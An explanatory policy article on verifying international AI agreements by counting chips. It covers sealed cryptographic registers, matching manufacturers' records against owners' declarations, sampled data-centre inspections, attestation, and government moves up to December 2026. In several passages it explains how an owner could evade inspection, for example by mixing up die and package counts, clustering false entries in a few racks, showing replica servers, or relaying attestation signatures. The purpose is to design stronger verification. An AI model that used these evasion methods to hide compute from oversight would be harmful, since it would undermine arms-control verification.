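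They could also use other suppliers' records. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper on enforcing AI agreements, point out that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory in advanced AI chips. Suppose each chip of one model needs six stacks of this memory, and the memory makers sold 6.6 million stacks for it, enough for 1.1 million chips. If the chip maker's register lists only 1 million chips, the other 600,000 stacks need an explanation.

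A register can list every die and still name the wrong customer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies that ended up with China's Huawei. Shell companies had ordered them, in violation of US export controls. TSMC presumably has records of these dies under the shell companies' names. A sealed register would have preserved evidence of how many dies there were, but it wouldn't have stopped the sale.

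TSMC's register would also omit chips that other factories make. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which produces processors for Huawei, could publish its own root. But the Chinese government influences both SMIC and the Chinese companies that own the chips, so SMIC's list would not be an independent check. Inspectors face the same problem with warheads, because one government controls both the production records and the declaration.

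According to Cankaya, neither the United States nor China would have to take the other's word for TSMC's record. China might still distrust the record, because TSMC depends on American technology and its largest customers are American. An early root would help with this too, because China would have less reason to suspect a list that TSMC sealed before the two countries began to bargain over it.

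### From die to server

A register has to define what counts as one chip. Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two dies in one package, so the 2 million dies in the Tom's Hardware headline would make only 1 million of these processors. Nvidia's Blackwell processors also contain two large dies each. If TSMC counts dies and owners count packages, half the production will seem to be missing.

Mixing dies and packages as units of count also gives an owner a way to cheat. Suppose it has two packages, one with dies A and B and the other with C and D. It hides the second package and declares A and B as two separate processors. The declared total of two is right, and an inspector who checks either entry will find a real die with the right identifier. To prevent this, the plant that assembles the packages should record which dies it puts in each one.

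One company then puts the package on a circuit board, another puts the board in a server, and the server goes to a data centre. The server's owner may know its serial number but not the identifiers of the dies inside. TSMC has the opposite problem. According to Evertiq's *No foolproof method to keep AI chips away from China, TSMC warns* (2025), the company's annual report states that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who ends up using its chips.

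The two registers can therefore be matched only if someone has recorded each step between them:

| Step | Who can record it |
|---|---|
| Which dies are in a package | The packaging plant |
| Which packages are on a board | The board's manufacturer |
| Which boards are in a server | The server's assembler |
| Which servers are at a site | The owner |

Each company could seal its own part and open it on request. Cankaya also mentions a 2019 scheme by Zhang and Guin, in which every company signs the ECID when it passes the chip on. A smuggler could refuse to sign, but the inspector would then know who had the chip last. Repairs complicate this, because a technician may replace a faulty board while the server keeps its old serial number. The owner would have to record the swap, or the new dies would seem to be missing and the old ones still in use.

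### Comparing production with holdings

Once the parties agree on what to count, they can take the number of chips produced and subtract those accounted for. The figures below are invented and describe one model of processor, counted by package, on 30 June.

| Category | Packages | Who must open the entries |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | 1,000,000 | The maker |
| Declared by owners | 920,000 | Each owner |
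| Scrapped | 15,000 | The last owner and the recycler |
| Exported to countries outside the agreement | 40,000 | The exporter |
| Remainder | 25,000 | The maker's customers, one after another |

Most of the remainder might have an innocent explanation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public database of who owns the world's AI chips, explains that chip companies often deliver to server assemblers rather than to the final owner, and that installation can take weeks or months more. Suppose the maker, its distributors and the assemblers open entries for 19,000 packages in warehouses and workshops. That leaves 6,000 unaccounted for. The inspector knows their identifiers and which company bought each one from the maker, but not where they are.

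All the figures must refer to the same day. If the maker counted up to 30 June and the owners only up to 31 March, chips delivered in between would appear to be missing.

The parties should also match individual identifiers, because the totals can match even when an owner cheats. An owner that wanted to hide 5,000 more processors could declare 5,000 invented ones in their place, and the remainder would still be 25,000. By checking identifiers, the inspector would find that 5,000 of the declared processors were never made and that 5,000 real ones were missing from the declarations. The inspector would also catch two owners that listed the same processor.

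But the inspector can't match sealed entries directly, because the maker and the owner use different salts, so the same processor has a different hash in each register. One solution is for the maker to give every processor a long random register number, include it as a separate field in its sealed entry, and tell only the buyer. The owner includes the same number in its own declaration. Both sides then open only this field for every entry, and the inspector compares the two lists.

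The inspector learns how many processors there are and which numbers have no match, but nothing about factory lots, models or locations. Owners that consider even their totals a trade secret could have an intermediary combine and shuffle their lists, or use a more complex cryptographic protocol.

The parties could also draw a sample from the maker's register. For each entry drawn, the maker opens the identifier and names the customer. The customer then opens the matching entry in its declaration, or shows that it sold or scrapped the processor. If it sold the processor, the inspector repeats the check with the buyer. If 6,000 of 1 million processors are missing from the owners' declarations, about 500 draws give a 95 per cent chance of selecting at least one of them. Sampling an owner's declaration could not reveal omitted processors, or omitted warheads, because it draws only from listed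 items.

An owner can easily hide processors by claiming to have destroyed them while they are still running. To make this harder, owners could keep their scrapped processors until an inspector had read the identifiers on a few of them. If 5,000 of the 15,000 processors declared scrapped were still in use, an inspector who asked to see ten at random would have a 98 per cent chance of picking at least one of those 5,000. Some dead chips may not respond to the adapter, though, so the parties would need another way to examine them.

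An unexplained remainder matters more under some agreements than others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would forbid anyone to keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 processors outside a monitored facility. Many small groups of processors could lawfully stay outside such facilities. Unless their owners declared them, they would become part of the remainder, and the inspector couldn't tell 6,000 processors in scattered offices from 6,000 in one secret data centre.

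### The gap today

Nobody can currently do this subtraction for the world's chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI to put the total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. They report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of these, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. But the facilities it has identified house only about 3 million, or 15 per cent of the total. More than 12 million chips therefore have a known owner but no publicly known location.

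Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, 1.12 million are attributed to China as a whole, and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or to owners the researchers couldn't identify. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million untraced. They give this as an order of magnitude and don't show a calculation. A million chips as powerful as H100s could fill 100 data centres of 10,000 chips each, about the smallest size that satellites can reliably spot.

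The word "traced" overstates the certainty of the larger figure. Epoch AI estimates each company's share of sales from financial reports and analysts' figures rather than following individual chips. For example, it attributes about 21 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft and converts this into a number of chips. The sales totals are also uncertain, with most of the 90 per cent confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* spanning a factor of about two. The estimates don't explicitly account for scrapped chips and don't cover every manufacturer. A maker's register would replace an estimated total with a list of chips, and the owners' registers would replace the estimated shares.

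Newer figures show which countries chips are in, but don't add to the number of chips with known owners. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, customs records suggest that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Any total quickly becomes outdated. The same page reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's processors in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

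If that growth continued for two years, chips that exist today would provide only about a sixth of the world's AI computing power. A register that began with new chips would therefore soon cover most of the total, even if the records of older ones were poor. Declarations from five companies would also cover a large part of it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Chips held by others would be harder to cover, and someone trying to hide chips would want them to be in that group.

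Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese figures, so a processor that a shell company bought in another country and sent to China is probably misclassified as belonging to one of the "other" owners. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 per cent of China's computing capacity for training AI, with a median of 10 per cent (CNAS (2025)), but that range is too wide to base a treaty on.

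Observers also disagree about how well outsiders can estimate China's domestic chip production. Some think American and Chinese intelligence agencies could each count the other's chips to within 5 per cent, at least while companies still keep ordinary business records. Others doubt this, noting that estimates of Huawei's 2025 production from the research firm SemiAnalysis and from Bloomberg differed by 50 per cent. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for Chinese computing capacity as lower bounds because so much is hidden. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the total an unanswered question and tries to estimate it both from the chips China has obtained and from the number its AI models must need.

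The sceptics seem to have the better case so far, though intelligence agencies may know more than they publish. As with warheads, even a 5 per cent error would matter after deep cuts. If outsiders missed 50,000 of a million Chinese chips and China agreed to keep only 100,000, it would really have 150,000. A sealed register from SMIC would reduce this error only if inspectors could check it against evidence that SMIC doesn't control, such as foreign suppliers' records of the memory and manufacturing equipment they sold to China.

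## Inspecting a data centre against sealed chip entries

Comparing an owner's register with the maker's can expose chips that nobody declared and chips that never existed, but inspectors have to visit the data centre to check that a declared chip is in the building where the owner says it is. The visit described here and its numbers are invented.

A state has declared 100,000 AI accelerators at one data centre. The site has ten halls of 10,000 accelerators each. A hall has 250 racks, a rack has five servers, and a server has eight accelerators. The register has one entry per accelerator, with five separately salted fields:

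- whether the entry describes a chip or is empty
- the chip's ECID
- the model
- the hall, rack, server and slot
- the date of installation

Each hall has its own branch of the tree, with 16,384 positions. The host fills the 6,384 spare positions with entries marked "empty" and shuffles the branch, so the root doesn't show how full a hall is.

### From the draw to the server

1. On 1 March the host publishes the root.
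2. On 10 March the inspectors arrive at the gate. Only then does a public draw pick a hall, which turns out to be hall 7. From that moment no equipment may enter or leave it.
3. The host opens the first field at all 16,384 positions for hall 7, and 10,000 of them are marked "chip". The inspectors count the servers, open a few to check that each has eight accelerators, and also get 10,000.
4. A second draw picks 300 of the 10,000 chip entries. The host opens them in full, and the inspectors go to the 300 slots and read the identifiers.
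5. The inspectors pick 300 installed accelerators at random from the floor plan and read their identifiers. Only then do they ask the host to open the matching entries.

If 100 of the hall's entries are false, step 4 has a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one. Step 5 checks for chips without entries. Suppose the host has moved 100 listed accelerators to a secret site and filled their slots with smuggled ones. The count in step 3 still comes to 10,000, but step 5 has a 95 per cent chance of finding a smuggled chip.

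| After this step | The inspector knows | Still sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Root published | That the host has fixed a register | Every entry |
| Hall 7 counted | That hall 7 has 10,000 declared accelerators | Their models, identifiers and slots; everything about the other nine halls |
| 300 entries opened and checked | The mix of models in hall 7, to within about 6 percentage points; whether the 300 entries are true | 9,700 entries in hall 7 and 90,000 elsewhere |
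| 300 installed chips checked | Whether those chips are in the register; a little about how often chips are replaced | About 9,400 entries in hall 7 and 90,000 elsewhere |

Inspectors can estimate the replacement rate from the installation dates. If the host fitted out the whole hall in 2025, a chip with a later date is probably a replacement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) cites a supercomputing centre that replaced about 0.45 per cent of its 1,056 Nvidia processors a year. At that rate, the roughly 600 entries opened in one visit would include about three chips replaced in the past year, which is too few to estimate the rate well.

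### Opening by chip, by rack or by hall

The host could open the entries for a whole rack or the whole hall, instead of for single chips. The table compares these choices when 100 of hall 7's entries are false.

| The host opens | Entries opened | Chance of exposure if the false entries are in 100 different racks | Chance if they are packed into three racks | What a competitor could learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
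| 300 random chips | 300 | 95% | 95% | The rough mix of models and ages |
| 8 random racks, with every chip checked | 320 | 98% | 9% | How the owner fills a rack and which models it puts together |
| The whole hall, with 300 random chips checked | 10,000 | 95% | 95% | The exact mix, the full floor plan and every replacement |

Sampling by rack is convenient for everyone, because the inspectors have to deal with only 40 servers, while 300 chips chosen at random would be spread over about 270. But, as with sampling by site, a host can usually escape detection by keeping all its false entries in a few racks.

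Opening the whole hall provides more evidence than the table shows. The inspector can compare all 10,000 identifiers with the maker's register and find invented ones without leaving the office. It also reveals the most to the inspector, whose government may have companies that compete with the owner.

A host can provide much of this evidence while revealing less. It could add the maker's random register number to each entry as a sixth field and open only that field for the whole hall, as it would when comparing the two registers. It would open the model and slot only for the sampled chips. The maker knows which model each number belongs to, so it would have to withhold this from the inspector.

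### What a year of visits reveals

Suppose the inspectors visit one hall every month, always drawn from all ten. After a year the host has opened only about 7 per cent of its entries, but the inspectors have probably been in seven of the ten halls, and they know the exact count and the approximate mix of models in each of those. They have also seen about 30 recently replaced chips, enough to estimate the failure rate to within about a third. If the halls are similar, the owner has few commercial secrets left.

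Four visits a year would reveal less than twelve, because the inspectors would see only three or four halls. If 1,000 false entries were spread evenly over the ten halls, even one visit would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing the host. But if the host put all 1,000 in one hall, the inspectors would have only a 34 per cent chance of choosing that hall in four visits, compared with 72 per cent in twelve. They could avoid this problem by drawing their 300 entries from all ten halls, but they would then have to enter every hall on every visit.

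The host can also open fewer entries per visit. If the count is reliable and no two entries describe the same slot, every false entry leaves one installed chip without an entry. A single sample then tests for both kinds of cheating, so the inspectors could skip step 5. They would lose the second chance to catch the host and would rely much more on the count.

Restricting who sees the opened entries would also limit exposure. Both sides could vet a small team of inspectors, who would check the entries on a computer that stays at the site and report only how many matched, say 300 out of 300. Their government would learn neither the chip models nor the counts. But it would have to trust its team's report, and the inspectors would still remember what they had seen. A permanent team would gradually learn the whole layout, while using a new team each time would let more people learn part of it.

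### Reading a chip in a working data centre

To read an ECID, an inspector has to connect the adapter to test pins inside a server that is normally running, so the operator may have to shut the server down and slide it out of the rack. The two samples of 300 would be spread across about 480 of the hall's 1,250 servers. At half an hour per server, five teams would need 48 hours. A training run that used the whole hall would have to pause or continue without some of its servers.

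It would be quicker for inspectors to choose 38 servers at random and read all eight chips in each. They would check 304 chips and visit about a seventh as many servers as they would to check 300 chips chosen at random. But if the host kept its 100 false entries together in 13 servers, it would have about a two in three chance of escaping detection.

The second draw should wait until the inspectors have closed the hall, because a host that learns the sample early only has to correct the entries in it. If 100 of 10,000 entries are false, a sample of 300 contains about three of them. With a day's notice, the host could bring those three accelerators from the secret site and put them in the right slots. The parties would also have to search the hall for spare accelerators before the draw, since the host could have hidden some there.

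The host may explain a missing accelerator by saying that it failed after 1 March and was replaced. At the failure rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, only about 3 per cent of samples would include a chip that failed in those nine days. That rate comes from about five replacements a year at one centre, so other centres could have a much higher one. But even if chips failed ten times as often, three failures in one sample would happen by chance only about once in 200 visits. The host can support a true claim of failure by recording each replacement in the register's updates and keeping the failed chip for inspection, like any scrapped one.

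Labels are weak evidence. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald recount that the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. The study recommends checking the credentials of everyone present, testing whether the equipment works, and inspecting the labels for signs of tampering.

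The host could also offer to print all 10,000 identifiers from its management software in a few seconds. This would avoid shutting anything down, but the host controls the software and could make it print whatever the register contains.

A better remote check is attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a random number from the inspector. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first and then confirming with attestation. The software can't forge a signature, but it could pass the random number to the right chip in another building and return that chip's signature. The inspector could prevent this by disconnecting the server from the network and checking it for hidden radios before sending the number.

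Attestation also depends on the key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that Nvidia's H100 has such a key but doubt that existing chips could protect it from the most capable states. A state that extracted the key could make another device sign in the chip's place. So in an agreement between rival states, inspectors would still need to read some chips with their own adapter. They should also take a few boards to a laboratory, because a host that builds its own boards could connect the test pins to a hidden circuit that returns a false identifier.

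### Asking the owner to send the chip

Avellar and Grunewald also propose a way to avoid site visits. The US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would keep a central registry of chip serial numbers and owners, and draw serial numbers from it at random. The owner of a selected chip would have to send it to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office within a set time, such as 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check the chip's identity and return it. BIS could lend the owner a spare in the meantime. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation or a visit.

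This solves several of the problems in hall 7. Nobody has to enter the data centre or see its layout, and the staff can examine the chip on a bench, away from the host's software. But the test shows only that the owner can produce the chip within two days, which might be long enough to fly it back from a neighbouring country. The study suggests requiring an established courier so that the owner can't easily send the chip from the wrong place, though a smuggler could bring it home before calling the courier.

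The proposal also works better for small samples than for large ones. Avellar and Grunewald argue that requests would add little to the replacements that data centres already make. In the invented data centre, a replacement rate of 0.45 per cent means 450 chips a year. Drawing 300 chips from all ten halls once a year would increase replacements by two thirds, and doing so every month would add 3,600, eight times the usual number. BIS could lighten the burden on each owner by spreading a few hundred requests over many owners, but it would then learn little about any one of them.

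BIS can't use return requests to find an unlisted chip, because it would have no number to draw. The requests also rely on a registry that BIS can read. A sealed version would be easy to design. BIS would draw a position in the tree, and the owner would open the entry at that position and send the chip it describes. BIS would learn about a chip only when the draw selected it. This may not be worth doing for American export controls, since BIS already collects shipment records. It would be more useful between rival states.

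### What studies of AI agreements propose

The inspection of hall 7 most resembles Scher and Thiergart's low-tech approach, in which each country reports where its AI data centres are, counts the chips in them and keeps a registry up to date. Inspectors then visit and check that a random sample of the expected chips is there. If visits are too infrequent to catch someone moving chips, cameras and controls at the perimeter would guard against this between visits. Scher and Thiergart consider a registry of owners and locations highly feasible in less than a year, but expect governments to find it politically difficult to give inspectors access.

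Their registry is an ordinary one that data-centre operators would report to a central regulator. Sealing it might reduce the political difficulty a little, because a state could commit to its list before agreeing to let anyone read it. Sealing it wouldn't make the visits less intrusive.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, concentrate on what the chips are doing. They separate checking declared uses of computing power from checking that there are no undeclared ones, which includes ruling out hidden data centres. They define "declared" as self-reported, "preferably via confidentiality-preserving technologies". A sealed register would fit that description, but it is not one of their six layers of verification, which are security features in chips, devices that monitor network traffic, sensors for things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews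 with staff, and national intelligence. They think states could probably circumvent the first three until researchers make more progress.

Harack, Trager and colleagues also focus on computation in *Verification for International AI Governance*. One of their schemes combines special verification hardware in data centres with a separate data centre that both sides trust, where they could run checks on sensitive data without exposing it. Harack and colleagues estimate that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assume that developers can train large models across many separate sites with little loss of efficiency. If that is right, inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones, and a register would need entries for far more places than the ten halls in this example.

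None of the three studies makes a sealed inventory one of its main proposals, partly because they focus on what chips are computing. An inspector can't learn that by confirming that hall 7 has the right 10,000 accelerators. But these schemes also need a reliable list of chips, because a monitoring device can only watch the chips it is connected to. A register could be ready sooner than much of the monitoring hardware. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the mechanisms most needed for treaties, such as meters built into chips, are also the least mature and need years of development, then several more years of deployment.

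### Government proposals by December 2026

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have proposed a sealed register of AI chips. The most obvious place for one would be the dialogue that the United States and China announced in September. The official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents.

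The agenda hasn't moved towards counting chips since then. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models and keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) mentions guarding against safety risks and keeping AI under human control. None of these accounts mentions a chip register or inspections. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami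 in mid-December.

Recent changes to American export policy affect chip records but do not move towards sealing them. A rule that took effect on 19 November ended the Data Center Validated End-User programme, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Avellar and Grunewald had cited that programme as a precedent because it required participants to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. The new rule requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. American-owned recipients there are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), although Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) assigns the reporting to the exporter or whoever transfers the chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill that passed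 a House committee in March 2026, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location.

Malaysia has announced the closest equivalent to a national declaration. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November that a law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and how many AI processors they import. According to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), the requirement will cover only processors subject to American export controls, and the government expects to present its data-centre bill to parliament in 2027. The minister did not say whether operators would have to give serial numbers or whether officials would inspect the sites (The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026)).

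Malaysian operators worry about exposing commercial secrets, which a sealed register is meant to protect. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the Malaysian press that most operators are bound by confidentiality agreements with their clients. He called for a secure reporting system that would let the authorities identify the affected sites without exposing those secrets. Sealed entries could form part of such a system, but operators would first have to record every chip's identifier, and so far the minister has asked only for the number of chips they import.
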